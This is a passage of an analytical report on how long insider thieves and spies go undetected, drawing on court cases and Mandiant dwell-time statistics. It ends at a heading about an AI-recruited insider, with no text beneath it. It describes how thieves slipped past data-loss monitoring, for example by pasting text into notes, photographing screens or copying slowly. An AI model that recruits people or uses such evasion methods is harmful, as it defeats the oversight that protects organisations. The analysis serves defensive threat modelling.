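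Google's car project became a separate company, Waymo, in December 2016, and sued Uber in February 2017. Waymo alleged that Levandowski had installed special software on his work laptop to reach the server, downloaded 9.7 gigabytes and connected an external drive to the laptop for eight hours. He then allegedly installed a new operating system, which would have wiped the laptop.

No public account describes an alert that caught any of this at the time. Waymo dates the trigger for its investigation to 13 December 2016, a year after the download. SC Magazine's *Waymo sues Uber and subsidiary Otto over alleged digital theft* reports that a supplier of lidar parts apparently copied Waymo by mistake on an e-mail containing a drawing of an Otto circuit board. The board closely resembled Waymo's own design. MacRumors (2017) reports that Waymo then examined Levandowski's old computer and found that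 he had downloaded the files about six weeks before resigning.

Google's network had its own record of the download, so wiping the laptop did not hide it. Gary Brown, a Google forensic engineer, relied on those network logs in sworn testimony, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Requests That Federal Judge Block Uber From Operating Its Self-Driving Tech*.

Google may have been suspicious before the e-mail. It had begun arbitration against Levandowski in October 2016, accusing him of luring away its staff. Even if that dispute led someone to check his downloads, the check came at least eight months after he left.

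The theft of the 14,000 files remains an allegation. Levandowski pleaded guilty in 2020 to stealing a single document, a tracker of the project's weekly progress, and prosecutors dropped the other counts. A judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison, but President Trump pardoned him in January 2021 before he began serving it.

### Three engineers on Apple's car project

Apple looked much sooner in the case of Xiaolang Zhang, who designed circuit boards for its self-driving car project. FBI agent Proudfoot (2018), in *United States of America v. Xiaolang Zhang*, sets out the order of events:

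1. On 30 April 2018, just back from paternity leave, Zhang told his supervisor that he was resigning to be near his sick mother in China. He then mentioned that he would be working for XMotors, a Chinese electric-car company.
2. The supervisor found him evasive and called in a member of Apple's security staff. Apple took his phones and laptop and cut off his access the same day.
3. On 1 May, staff began reviewing his network history, his badge records and the camera footage.
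4. On 2 May they interviewed him again. He denied having been on the premises during his leave, then admitted it when they told him what they knew. He also admitted taking data and equipment, and fetched his wife's laptop, which held about 40 gigabytes in one folder.

A conversation triggered the investigation, and records provided the evidence within two days. In one database, Zhang had generated 3,390 rows of activity on 28 and 29 April, more than twice as many as in the nine months from July 2017 to March 2018. Cameras had filmed him leaving the building with a large box on the Saturday night.

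A rule that compared Zhang's activity with his own past activity could easily have flagged that weekend, but Proudfoot describes no alert before the resignation. An alert on the Saturday would have sped up detection by only two days. It would also have missed the two circuit boards and the server, which Zhang said he had taken before his leave began on 1 April. The FBI arrested him at San Jose airport on 7 July, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Apple Employee Indicted On Theft Of Trade Secrets* (2018). He pleaded guilty in August 2022, Fortune (2022) reports.

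Weibao Wang worked on the same project and resigned a few weeks before Zhang. By then he had held a signed job offer from a competitor for more than four months. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Weibao Wang* (2023) alleges that Apple staff reviewed access logs in May 2018, after he had left, and saw that he had opened large amounts of sensitive material in his last days at Apple.

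The indictment gives no reason for the review. Zhang resigned on April 30, and agents searched both men's homes on the same day in June, so Zhang's case may well have prompted it. If so, Apple found Wang much as the State Department found Abraham Lemma, by searching its records after someone else's theft.

It is also unclear how long Wang had been taking files. Five of the six counts against him concern April 2018, but one charges him with taking the project's entire source code on about 11 August 2016. If that date is right, he went unnoticed for about 21 months. But the copy that agents found at his home dated from around the time he left, and the indictment does not explain the earlier date. Wang flew to Guangzhou on the night of the search, so no jury has heard the allegations.

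A colleague raised the alarm about Jizhong Chen, another engineer on the car project. South China Morning Post's *Chinese man Jizhong Chen ‘stole Apple’s future-car secrets for company in China’* reports that the colleague saw him taking photographs in a secure workspace on 11 January 2019. Apple then found more than 2,000 confidential files on his personal computer, according to CNN (2019), and photographs of his work screen that had bypassed its network monitoring.

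Chen told investigators that the pictures were for applications to other jobs inside Apple, but prosecutors alleged that he had applied to a Chinese self-driving car company. Agents arrested him a day before he was due to fly to China, according to *Chinese engineer charged in theft of Apple car secrets* (2019). He had also backed up his work computer to his own hard drive, a large transfer that an endpoint agent should record. Nobody is reported to have asked about the transfer before the colleague saw the camera.

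### Linwei Ding's thousand files

Linwei Ding wrote software for the data centres where Google trains its AI models. From 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023, he uploaded confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account. Prosecutors put the total at more than 500 files in the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Linwei Ding* (2024) and more than 1,000 in the indictment that replaced it a year later.

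Ding pasted material from the original documents into the Notes application on his work laptop, saved the notes as PDFs and uploaded those. Ruth Calder's printout and the Word documents that Aurelio Perez-Lugones allegedly printed involved the same method. Ding uploaded a thousand files over 346 days, about three a day, so a daily volume limit that would have stopped Levandowski at once might never have stopped Ding.

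A Chinese start-up offered him the post of chief technology officer in June 2022, and by May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan, to develop systems for training large AI models. He did not tell Google about the offer or the company.

On 2 December 2023, while in China, Ding uploaded more files to a different personal account, and Google's monitoring detected this within six days. He told an investigator that he wanted the files as evidence of his work and did not intend to leave. On 8 December he signed a statement that he had deleted all the non-public information in his possession.

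The alert counts as proactive because it came before any outside sign of theft that prosecutors describe, but it came 566 days after his first upload. Public documents do not explain why this upload raised an alarm when a thousand earlier files had not. He was in China at the time, which may have mattered because Google restricts network access from there.

Google seems not to have searched Ding's older activity at that point, although the records existed. He resigned on 26 December. About three days later, Google learned that he had pitched Zhisuan to investors in Beijing as its chief executive. It then locked his laptop, searched his network history and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023.

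Ding had three weeks to act between the alert and the full search. He booked a one-way ticket to Beijing for 7 January. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that he also downloaded the stolen material to his own computer less than two weeks before leaving Google. He had signed the statement before that download.

The badge records misled Google as well. On 4, 6 and 8 December another employee scanned Ding's badge at the office so that he would appear to be in California. If Ding had connected from a Chinese address on those days, the mismatch should have set off an impossible-location signal, but the indictment does not mention such a signal. Investigators discovered the deception from camera footage on 29 December.

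At trial, Ding did not dispute copying the documents. His lawyers argued that the documents did not legally qualify as trade secrets, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026). In January 2026, the jury convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*.

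Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that the judge threw out part of the verdict on 20 August. The judge found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended, when he uploaded the files, that China's government would benefit, but left the theft convictions in place. On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to a day short of a year in prison, describing a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google’s property", according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. Ding is appealing, and the State Department has since sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

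### Allegations from 2025 and 2026

Monitoring appears to have played a larger part in detection in two newer cases, though neither account has been tested at trial. The AI company xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, in August 2025. It alleged that he copied confidential files to a personal system on 25 July, three days before he resigned to join OpenAI, and that he renamed files and deleted logs to hide the copying. According to xAI, its staff discovered the copying on 11 August during a routine review of logs from its data-loss-prevention software. If so, detection took 17 days and required no outside tip, although his resignation had by then given the company a reason to look.

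In February 2026 prosecutors charged three engineers with stealing trade secrets, including designs for Google's phone processors, and sending some of them to Iran. They allege that Google's security systems detected file transfers by one of the three, Samaneh Ghandali, and that the company revoked her access in August 2023. They also allege that she then signed a statement that she had shared nothing, and that in December 2023, the night before a flight to Iran, she photographed the work computer screen of her husband, who was employed by another technology company. If the allegations are true, she had switched to a method that file monitoring would not record.

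Apple has brought two suits that show how departing employees can avoid exit checks. Apple (2025) sued Di Liu, a senior engineer on its Vision Pro headset. According to press accounts of the complaint, he said he was leaving for family and health reasons when he had accepted a job at Snap, a competitor. As a result, he kept his access during his notice period and allegedly used it to copy files.

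In July 2026, Apple sued OpenAI and two of its employees, Chang Liu and Tang Yew Tan, both formerly of Apple (Apple, 2026). Apple alleges that Tan told recruits to hide their new employer and circulated an internal Apple document on the security checks for departing staff. Liu, an electrical engineer, left Apple in January 2026, ignored requests for an exit interview and kept a work laptop. Over several weeks, he allegedly used a previously unknown login bug to download dozens of hardware files while working for OpenAI. Server logs helped Apple check the few other users affected by the bug, and it does not believe they took anything.

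Some public accounts omit how the theft was discovered. When the U.S. Department of Justice announced a 46-month sentence for Chenguang Gong, it focused on the more than 3,600 files on missile-detection technology that he took from a Los Angeles-area employer.

### Whether monitoring found the thefts or reconstructed them

The dates below come partly from allegations. Ding appears twice because Google discovered his two sets of uploads separately.

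| Person | First known or alleged theft | First alert | Trigger | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levandowski | 19 November 2015 | 13 December 2016 | Supplier's misdirected e-mail | 390 |
| Wang | 11 August 2016 | May 2018 | Log review after he had left | 628 to 658 |
| Zhang, equipment | Before 1 April 2018 | 30 April 2018 | Resignation and evasive answers | At least 30 |
| Zhang, files | About 28 April 2018 | 30 April 2018 | Resignation and evasive answers | About 2 |
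| Chen | 11 January 2019 at the latest | January 2019 | Colleague saw him taking photographs | Unknown |
| Ding, first uploads | 21 May 2022 | 29 December 2023 | News of his investor pitch | 587 |
| Ding, later upload | 2 December 2023 | By 8 December 2023 | Data-loss monitoring | Up to 6 |
| Xuechen Li | 25 July 2025 | 11 August 2025 | Log review after he had left, according to xAI | 17 |

Monitoring clearly detected the problem before a person did only in the case of Ding's later upload, though it may also have done so with Li and Ghandali. A log review also exposed Wang, but only after he had left, and the review may have happened only because of Zhang. With Levandowski, Zhang and Chen, a person first noticed something odd, and the company then used its records to reconstruct the theft.

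The three alerts that do seem to have come first date from 2023 or later, so the tools may have improved, but three is a small number and two of the cases rest on allegations. Companies, like governments, may also have caught other people this way and dismissed them quietly. Levandowski's case, on the other hand, could make detection look easier than it usually is, because his new supplier e-mailed his old employer, which does not happen in most thefts.

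### What carries over to espionage

A thief about to leave for a rival has only a few weeks to take everything, so his downloads spike, as Zhang's did. He can risk leaving a trail if he expects to be in another job or another country by the time anyone reads it. A spy who wants to keep his access has to avoid such a trail. He can take a few documents a week for years, and no resignation prompts his employer to review his activity.

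Rival companies also expose thieves in ways that intelligence services do not, because a start-up has to order parts, recruit staff and pitch to investors. Waymo learned of Otto's circuit board, and Google learned of Zhisuan's presentation, through this kind of activity.

The thieves who stayed in their jobs are therefore the better comparison, and they took much longer to come under suspicion. Ding went unsuspected for almost 19 months, and Wang for about 21 if the 2016 date is right. Those periods are close to Lemma's 20 months or more and Korbein Schultz's 21, though with so few cases the similarity could easily be chance. Ding's case is the most informative because Google makes cloud software, restricted the files he took to people who needed them, and had a data-loss system running throughout. He got past that system by pasting text into notes, which any spy with a networked computer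 could do.

Searching records after the fact also works well in trade-secret cases, since Google found a year of uploads just by looking at Ding's history. His case also suggests that a single alert should prompt a search of everything the person has moved before anyone accepts an explanation.

Agencies could also copy the companies' checks on departing employees. Jareh Dalke offered secrets to a supposed foreign official only after leaving the NSA, and his less than four weeks of activity there would have been quick to review. Such a check would not have caught Montes, who was still working at the DIA 16 years after she joined.

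## What attacker dwell time says about detection speed

The company cases are too few to show a trend. Breach responders, the firms that organisations hire after someone breaks into their computers, have far more data. Mandiant, which Google now owns, has published a median dwell time for every year since 2011. The median fell from 416 days in 2011 to 10 in 2023, then rose to 14 in 2025. The overall fall of about 97% would strongly support premise 1 if it applied to insiders, but nearly all of these intruders were outside hackers, and many revealed themselves.

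### How Mandiant counts the days

Dwell time, the hacking equivalent of the undetected period, is the number of days an attacker is present before detection. Mandiant (2023) uses the median, so half of the attackers stayed longer. The count starts at the earliest evidence investigators can find, so it may be too low if the victim has already deleted its oldest logs.

The endpoint of the count is less clear for 2011, the first year of the series. Mandiant's *M-Trends* report on that year labels the 416 days as time before detection, but the chart's heading refers to the time until "Mandiant's involvement". That would include any delay between noticing the break-in and hiring Mandiant.

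The data cover only Mandiant's clients, leaving out organisations that hired another firm, dealt with the attack themselves or never noticed it. The missing cases include very short intrusions as well as long ones, because a company that blocks a hacker within an hour rarely needs outside help. SecurityWeek cautions in *The Battle Continues* that the statistics are not complete or accurate for the world as a whole. Mandiant also sells detection and response services, although its figures come from investigations rather than customer surveys.

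Mandiant groups intrusions by the year it investigated them, whereas PERSEREC groups spies by the year they started spying. A hacker who broke in during 2015 and was still there in 2023 can therefore appear in the 2023 figures, which makes right truncation less of a problem. But finding old intrusions pushes median dwell time up. In 2017 the median for Europe, the Middle East and Africa rose from 106 days to 175. Bisson (2018) quotes Stuart McKenzie, a Mandiant vice president, who attributed part of the rise to finding attackers who had been active for several hundred days. He called finding them "obviously a positive development".

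### The yearly figures

| Year investigated | Median dwell time in days |
|---|---|
| 2011 | 416 |
| 2012 | 243 |
| 2013 | 229 |
| 2014 | 205 |
| 2015 | 146 |
| 2016 | 99 |
| 2017 | 101 |
| 2018 | 78 |
| 2019 | 56 |
| 2020 | 24 |
| 2021 | 21 |
| 2022 | 16 |
| 2023 | 10 |
| 2024 | 11 |
| 2025 | 14 |

The table's figures for 2011 and for 2021 onwards come directly from Mandiant or Google. Those for 2012 to 2020 come from republished press releases and other accounts of Mandiant's reports: SecurityWeek for 2012 to 2014, Bruneau's *A Look at the Mandiant M-Trends 2016 Report* (2016) for 2015, Bisson for 2016 and 2017, Intelligent CIO Europe for 2018, Security MEA's *FireEye releases FireEye Mandiant M-Trends 2020 report* (2020) for 2019, and SecurityWeek's *Breaches Detected Faster, But Ransomware Surge a Major Factor* for 2020.

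The 2020 figure covers October 2019 to September 2020 rather than the calendar year, and Google Cloud (2022) gives the next period as the 15 months to December 2021. Mandiant's median rose from 99 to 101 days in 2017, although Mandiant described the rise from 10 to 11 days in 2024 as the first increase since its reports began in 2010.

### Who noticed the intruder

In 2011, 94% of Mandiant's clients learned of a break-in from an outsider, such as the police, and 6% discovered it themselves. By 2025, 52% discovered it themselves, according to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026). Another 34% heard from outsiders, and the remaining 14% heard from the attackers, usually because the attackers wanted money.

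| Year | Median when the victim noticed | Median when someone else told the victim |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 50.5 days | 184 days |
| 2020 | 12 days | 73 days |
| 2022 | 13 days | 19 days |
| 2024 | 10 days | 26 days |
| 2025 | 9 days | 25 days |

The first column is the best evidence in the series that monitoring has improved. Organisations that found intruders themselves took a median of 50.5 days in 2018 and 9 days in 2025. But SC Media's *Cyberattack impact not impacted by reduced intruder dwell times* reports that this median rose from 12 to 18 days in 2021, while the overall median fell that year.

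The second column is harder to interpret. Its 2018 figure of 184 days comes from Dark Reading's *Organizations taking less time to detect breaches* (2019). In 2022 Mandiant apparently counted messages from attackers as outside notification, since the internal and external shares for that year add up to 100%. For 2024, *M-Trends 2025* (Kutscher, 2025) lists notifications from attackers separately, with a median of 5 days. The rise from 19 to 26 days could therefore come from moving the quickest notifications into their own category. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* compares the 25 days for 2025 with 11 days a year earlier, but 11 days was the median for all cases.

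### How ransom demands lower the median

In a ransomware attack, criminals encrypt a victim's files and demand payment to restore them. They have to reveal themselves to get paid. In 2020, the median dwell time was 5 days for ransomware and 45 days for all other attacks.

In an invented example, a responder investigates 11 break-ins in the first year and 15 in the second. Nine each year involve hidden intruders, who stay undetected for the same lengths of time in both years. The rest are ransomware attacks, which rise from two to six.

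| | Hidden intruders, days | Ransomware attackers, days | Median of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 10, 15, 25, 40, 60, 90, 150, 300, 500 | 3, 5 | 40 |
| Second year | 10, 15, 25, 40, 60, 90, 150, 300, 500 | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 15 |

The overall median dwell time falls from 40 days to 15, although nobody has gotten better at finding hidden intruders, whose median is 60 days in both years. The median also doesn't reflect how long the worst cases last. If the 500-day intruder had stayed for 5,000 days, every median in the example would be the same.

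Something similar happened in Mandiant's data for 2020. Ransomware rose from 14% of its cases to 25%, and the overall median fell from 56 days to 24. Mandiant itself called the surge in ransomware a "major factor". The regional figures fit this explanation:

- In the Americas, where more than 27% of cases involved ransomware, the median fell from 60 days to 17.
- In the Asia-Pacific region, where ransomware cases declined, it rose from 54 days to 76.
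- In Europe, the Middle East and Africa, it rose from 54 days to 66.

The pattern recurred in 2023. The median dwell time in Asia-Pacific dropped from 33 days to 9, and Mandiant (2024) suggested that fast-moving ransomware could be the reason, because it made up a larger share of cases there than in any other region. TechTarget reports that the median for ransomware cases fell from 9 days to 5 that year, perhaps only because the criminals worked faster.

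Even detection by the victim's own staff can depend on the attacker's timing. In 2025 victims discovered 41% of ransomware attacks themselves, but some may have noticed the attack when their files no longer opened. Steven Stone, a senior director at Mandiant, told Dark Reading that quick detection of ransomware might simply reflect when the attackers activated it.

Ransom demands do not explain the whole fall, though. Without ransomware, the median went from 45 days in 2020 to 36 in 2021. The figures for 2025 also allow a rough check:

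1. Ransomware made up 13% of cases, and attackers notified 44% of those victims, or about 6% of all victims.
2. Attackers notified 14% of all victims, so about 8% of all cases involved a message from the attacker but no ransomware. Many of these were probably threats to publish stolen data.
3. Together, ransomware and these other announced attacks made up about 21% of cases.
4. At least half of all intrusions lasted 14 days or less. Even if every case in the 21% was that short, so were at least 29 of the other 79 in every 100, or about 37%.

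More than a third of the attackers who neither used ransomware nor announced themselves were therefore found within two weeks. In 2011, half of all attackers went undetected for more than a year. Changes in Mandiant's clients and their attackers could explain some of the difference, but better detection plausibly explains much of it.

The recent rise from 10 days to 14 needs the same caution, because the median can rise when more intruders stay hidden, even if defenders have not become worse at finding them. Ransomware fell from 23% of cases in 2023 to 13% in 2025, and Mandiant attributes the latest increase largely to espionage and to North Koreans working under false identities.

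### Intruders who stay hidden

The median dwell time for espionage intrusions investigated in 2025 was 122 days, almost nine times the overall median. The hackers behind these intrusions are the closest match to covert spies like Ana Montes, while ransomware attackers are more like public leakers.

Hackers using BRICKSTORM, a backdoor that lets intruders return to a network unnoticed, stayed undetected even longer. According to SecurityWeek, Google's researchers linked the campaign to a Chinese group called UNC5221 and related Chinese hackers. Mandiant had been tracking the campaign since March 2025 at law firms, software companies and firms that handle other companies' business processes. The intruders spent an average of 393 days in their victims' networks. Because this is an average rather than a median, a few very long intrusions could have raised it, and it cannot be compared directly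 with the 122 days.

The intruders went undetected for so long partly because they put the backdoor on network equipment, such as the devices that connect remote staff. Many companies run monitoring software on laptops and servers but often cannot install it on this equipment. *M-Trends 2026* describes how BRICKSTORM ran in the memory of such devices, which left little for investigators to examine (Kutscher, 2026).

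Short log retention made the investigations harder. A company that keeps logs for the standard 90 days and finds an intruder on day 393 has lost the records of the first 303 days. Google Cloud reports that the evidence of how the hackers first got in often no longer existed.

State hackers have also targeted telephone companies and infrastructure. Help Net Security reports that a group resembling Salt Typhoon, a set of Chinese hackers known for breaking into telecoms networks, collected passwords using the traffic-recording tools built into network devices. In February 2024, US agencies said that another Chinese group, Volt Typhoon, had kept access to some infrastructure networks for at least five years. According to SecurityBrief UK, a July 2026 Google report on the public sector similarly found that state espionage groups had in some cases kept access for years.

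These campaigns are not a random sample, since researchers publicise them partly because they lasted so long. But they show that some spies can stay for years even when the median dwell time is two weeks.

### What the insider surveys measure

Mandiant's figures include one group of actual insiders. North Korean IT workers use false identities to get remote jobs at foreign companies, which then give them accounts and passwords. The workers' median dwell time in 2025 was also 122 days, and Help Net Security reports that several went undetected for more than a year.

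An employer can catch workers hired under false identities by checking an identity document or asking them to appear in person. Neither check would expose an ordinary employee who turns spy, because he is who he claims to be. A worker under a false identity who mainly wants the salary may never copy a file, so there may be no theft for monitoring software to detect.

Verizon, a telecoms company that also sells security services, publishes a broader annual survey, the *Data Breach Investigations Report*. In the 2024 edition, insiders were involved in 35% of breaches, but about three-quarters of those were mistakes, such as sending data to the wrong person. The 35% figure measures how often insiders are involved in breaches, not how long a deliberate thief goes unnoticed.

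The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, surveys organisations about the cost of insider incidents. In its 2025 study, the average incident took 81 days to contain, down from 86 in 2023. More than half of the incidents in the 2025 study involved carelessness, not malice. DTEX Systems, which sells software for detecting insider risks, sponsored both studies, and Proofpoint, another security company, sponsored the 2022 edition. Both companies benefit if customers believe that insider incidents are common and expensive.

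Time to contain an incident also differs from the undetected period, because it measures how long an organisation takes to stop the harm after discovering it. Ruth Calder was arrested 120 days after the first suspicion. Even if her agency had suspended her one day after that suspicion, she would still have spied unnoticed for 560 days.

### Insiders with valid passwords

Hackers often use real accounts too. Mandiant found that attackers had used valid credentials in every case it handled in 2011, and that only 54% of the compromised machines contained malware. Investigators identified the rest through traces such as remote connections, leftover scripts and records of file access.

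An outsider with a stolen password still has to connect from somewhere, learn the layout of the network and often move through machines that the account's real owner never uses. Each step can trigger an alert. An insider like Montes can avoid these steps because she sits at her own desk and opens files she needs for her job.

For this reason, careful insiders probably go undetected for longer than hackers with the same aims, though the published data don't allow a direct test. The recent insiders who lasted longer, Linwei Ding, Abraham Lemma and Korbein Schultz, were detected or arrested after about 19 to 21 months or more, roughly five times the espionage median of 122 days. But this comparison leaves out any insiders whose employers caught them early and quietly dismissed them.

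Mandiant's series therefore supports a narrower claim than premise 1, namely that organisations that monitor their computers have become better at noticing outside hackers, particularly on machines where monitoring software runs. Mandiant's reports do not give the median dwell time for employees who secretly pass on files they are allowed to open, which is the figure relevant to premise 3.

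## Faster theft against faster detection

Dwell time and the undetected period are both measured in days. A longer period matters mainly because it lets a thief take more, so catching insiders sooner reduces losses only if they don't also steal faster. One person can now copy documents far faster than during the Cold War.

### Loss as a rate multiplied by time

In its simplest form, the loss is L = r × T, where *r* is the number of pages taken per day and *T* is the number of days the theft lasts. In an invented example, one spy takes 300 pages a year for 20 years. Another insider copies 500,000 pages in a week, and the FBI arrests him a month later.

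| | Slow spy | Fast copier |
|---|---|---|
| Pages a day | 0.8 | 71,400 |
| Time spent taking pages | 20 years | 7 days |
| First theft to arrest | 20 years | about 5 weeks |
| Pages lost | 6,000 | 500,000 |

The FBI catches the fast copier about 200 times sooner, but he takes 83 times as much. To limit the theft to 6,000 pages, someone would have to stop him about two hours after he started. Arresting him on day 8 instead of in the fifth week would not save any pages, because he finished copying on day 7. *T* is therefore the time he spends stealing, which can be much shorter than the time he goes undetected.

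Some pages also do more harm than others. If *v* is the average harm per page, the loss becomes L = v × r × T. The slow spy then does more harm than the fast copier if his pages are on average more than 83 times as harmful.

A document's value can change with time, too. Matthew Diaz, a Navy lawyer at Guantanamo Bay, printed a secret list of 551 detainees and posted it to a civil rights lawyer in January 2005. According to Herbig, Diaz's defence argued at trial that the government had itself released all the information by April 2006.

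Finally, much of the harm may come early, as when Aldrich Ames handed over the names of more than ten sources about two months after he began spying. If *F* is the harm from the first handover, the loss is L = F + v × r × T, with *T* now counted from that handover. Catching the spy in his second year instead of his ninth reduces v × r × T but not *F*.

### How spies moved from film to files

PERSEREC's researchers also recorded which American spies used information technology, such as computers, disks and e-mail, in their spying.

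| Decade in which spying began | People | Used information technology |
|---|---|---|
| 1970s | 30 | 4 (13%) |
| 1980s | 72 | 11 (15%) |
| 1990s | 28 | 10 (36%) |
| 2000s | 32 | 21 (66%) |
| 2010–2015 | 7 | 6 (86%) |

The trend is clear, but the percentages are rough because, as Herbig warns, press and court accounts often leave out such details. A spy who began in the 1970s may also have first used a computer decades later, as Kendall and Gwendolyn Myers did.

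The form in which spies passed information also changed. Original documents fell from 51% of the methods mentioned for the 1947–1979 cohort to 30% for the 1990–2015 cohort, and photographs and film of documents fell from 22% to 5%. Electronic files rose from 3% to 28%, and information passed from memory rose from 5% to 14%.

The way spies deliver information has changed less than the way they collect it. Meetings in person made up 63% of the known delivery methods in the earliest cohort and 57% in the latest. Of the 27 people since 2000 who used information technology, 20 copied or downloaded files from computers, but only 12 are known to have sent them by e-mail. Others mailed CDs. A spy who copies files in minutes may therefore still have to wait weeks for a meeting, and an alert in that time could prevent the loss.

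### What four people took

| Person | What the count measures | Count | Time spent taking it | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dongfan Chung | Pages taken home | 300,000 | About 20 years | 41 pages |
| Chelsea Manning | Diplomatic cables copied and passed on | 251,287 | 13 days | 19,300 cables |
| Edward Snowden | Documents removed from networks | More than 1.5 million | About 10 months | 4,900 documents |
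| Harold Martin | Data found after his arrest | 50 terabytes | About 20 years | 7 gigabytes |

The four counts measure different things, so the last column gives only a rough idea of speed. A cable or document may have one page or a hundred, and a terabyte may hold millions of pages of text or a few large databases.

Chung was an engineer on the space shuttle for Boeing and its predecessors. From the mid-1980s he took home paper manuals and reports, and he sent some of them to China. He once sent 27 volumes on the B-1 bomber through a Chinese consulate. The FBI learned of him only after it searched the home of another Chinese agent in October 2005 and found Chung's name in an address book. He had kept the rest of the documents in crawl spaces, under the stairs and in the fireplace. Herbig notes that none of these were marked as classified.

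Manning was an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq. She read out Manning (2013), *Statement in Support of Providence Inquiry*, when she pleaded guilty to some of the charges. In it she describes copying two databases of military incident reports, one for Iraq and one for Afghanistan. Each copy took about a week and ran in the background while she did other work. She says she first made the copies as a backup, on a disc she labelled and kept in the open. On 8 January 2010 she carried the disc out in her trouser pocket, and on 3 February, while on leave in Maryland, she sent the files to WikiLeaks.

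Chelsea Manning downloaded the diplomatic cables between 28 March and 9 April with wget, a free program that fetches every file on a list. WikiLeaks (2011) gives the total as 251,287 cables, while an early charge sheet, quoted by The Washington Times (2010), listed "more than 150,000". Firewall logs recorded the downloads, and an official who analysed them found no sign that she had bypassed any protection, according to Courthouse News. She had permission to read the cables, and a colleague had e-mailed the analysts a link to them with instructions to use them.

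In an internet chat, Manning told Adrian Lamo, a former hacker, what she had done, and he reported her to the authorities. No log is known to have alerted them. Manning was in custody by the end of May 2010.

Snowden was a contractor who maintained computer systems for the NSA in Hawaii. According to the House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016), he began mass downloads on 12 July 2012, using wget and a similar program that the NSA provided for administrators. The volume set off no alerts because his job included moving large amounts of data between servers. Another administrator noticed that Snowden's network drive was unusually full and asked him about it, but Snowden gave an explanation that was consistent with his work.

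When Snowden changed jobs in spring 2013, his new desk lacked the type of computer he had been using to get files out, so he drove 20 minutes to his old office after hours to keep using the one there, although his new job gave him no reason to visit. In May he told his supervisor that he needed medical leave, and flew to Hong Kong. His employer started looking for him and reported him to the NSA two days later, on 5 June 2013. The Guardian published its first article from his documents that day, 328 days after the downloads began, and he named himself as the source four days later.

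The House Intelligence Committee (2016) called the figure of 1.5 million an estimate in its press release, and its staff did not interview Snowden or his colleagues directly. The figure covers documents removed from the networks, whether or not anyone else has seen them. By August 2016 the press had published or referred to fewer than 1,500 of them, or less than 0.1%. Snowden says he never shared the full set.

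Martin's indictment dated his first thefts to August 1996 (Fortune, 2017), and he was found with 50 terabytes of data (SiliconANGLE, *Former NSA contractor sentenced to 9 years for stealing secret documents*, 2019). His thefts went undetected for 20 years, until he came under suspicion over the Shadow Brokers' leak (Washington Examiner, *Ex-NSA contractor sentenced to nine years in prison for stealing secret documents*, 2019).

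DW's *Ex-NSA contractor jailed over stolen data* (2019) reports that the judge found no evidence that Martin meant to pass anything on. His hoarding still did harm. *Former Government Contractor Sentenced to Nine Years in Federal Prison*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Maryland, says prosecutors told the court that the government often has to treat stolen material as compromised and change or abandon the programmes concerned.

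### Whether volume is the wrong measure

One objection to comparing page counts is that leaking a few names can lead to more deaths than leaking a large archive. The official reviews of Snowden's documents offer some support for this. According to the House Intelligence Committee, the Defense Department examined all 1.5 million as a precaution and had identified 13 high-risk issues by June 2016, so most of the danger may have come from a small part of the collection.

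Manning made a similar point in her own defence, saying that incident reports usually lost their sensitivity within 48 to 72 hours and that most of the cables were unclassified. She had an interest in playing down the harm, and she admitted that she had been less sure the cables were harmless than she was about the other material.

A long career also gives a spy access to secrets that did not exist when he started. Suppose an agency has 20 secret sources at any time and recruits five new ones a year to replace those who leave. Someone who copies its current files in one week gets 20 names. A spy who stays for 20 years and learns every new name gets 120, the original 20 plus the 100 recruited since.

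Someone who copies a whole archive takes the valuable pages along with the worthless ones, and doesn't need to know which are which because the recipient can search the files later. Page counts are a poor way to compare the harm done by two thieves who had access to different material. They are more useful for comparing what the same person could have taken by hand and by computer.

The other objection is that bulk copying is the easiest behaviour to flag. An analyst might read 50 cables on a busy day, while Manning downloaded an average of 19,300 a day. A rule that flagged anyone who took more than 1,000 in a day would have caught her on 28 March. Stopping her that evening would have prevented her from copying about 232,000 of the cables.

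Such a rule might have missed Snowden, because it has to exempt administrators who move files in bulk for their jobs. A thief can also stay below the limit, as Linwei Ding may have done at Google with about three uploads a day. Even then, the limit reduces the loss. At 100 cables a day, Manning would have needed almost seven years to copy the same archive.

Good monitoring could therefore lengthen the time that spies and leakers go undetected. If it catches the reckless copiers on their first day and forces the careful ones to slow down, the remaining thieves will go undetected for years but take far less. The slow spy in the invented example looks like a worse security failure than the fast copier if time to arrest is the only measure.

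### When earlier detection limits the damage

Earlier detection helps while the insider is still collecting. In mid-February 2010 Manning sent WikiLeaks a single cable about Iceland's banking dispute with Britain and the Netherlands, and she says it was online within hours. She began downloading the full cable archive about six weeks later. An analyst in Baghdad had little reason to read about Icelandic banks, so a quick audit of who had opened the cable might have led to her before then. It would have been too late to protect the incident reports, which WikiLeaks already had.

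An alarm can also help if it comes after the copying but before the handover. Manning did not take the cables out of her secure workspace until 10 April, so an alert at any point in the 13 days of downloading could have prevented all of them from leaking. She had earlier kept the incident reports for 26 days after taking them out of the building. Snowden began contacting journalists in December 2012 but did not leave for Hong Kong until the following May, and the NSA might have recovered many of his files if it had found him before he left.

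Once the recipient has the material, earlier detection helps only if the owner can still make the material less useful. An agency can replace a stolen code or move a source to safety, and the sooner it discovers the theft, the less time the recipient has to exploit it. To take these steps, the agency needs to know what was taken more urgently than who took it. It can do little about a weapon design that a rival has already copied or a diplomat's candid opinion that is already online.

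Manning could not have taken much more by the time Lamo reported her. The Army had removed her from the secure workspace on 8 May after an altercation, and WikiLeaks already had the cables. Her arrest did not get them back, and in August 2011, some 15 months later, WikiLeaks released 133,887 of them in about a week.

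## How long an AI-recruited insider could expect to go unnoticed

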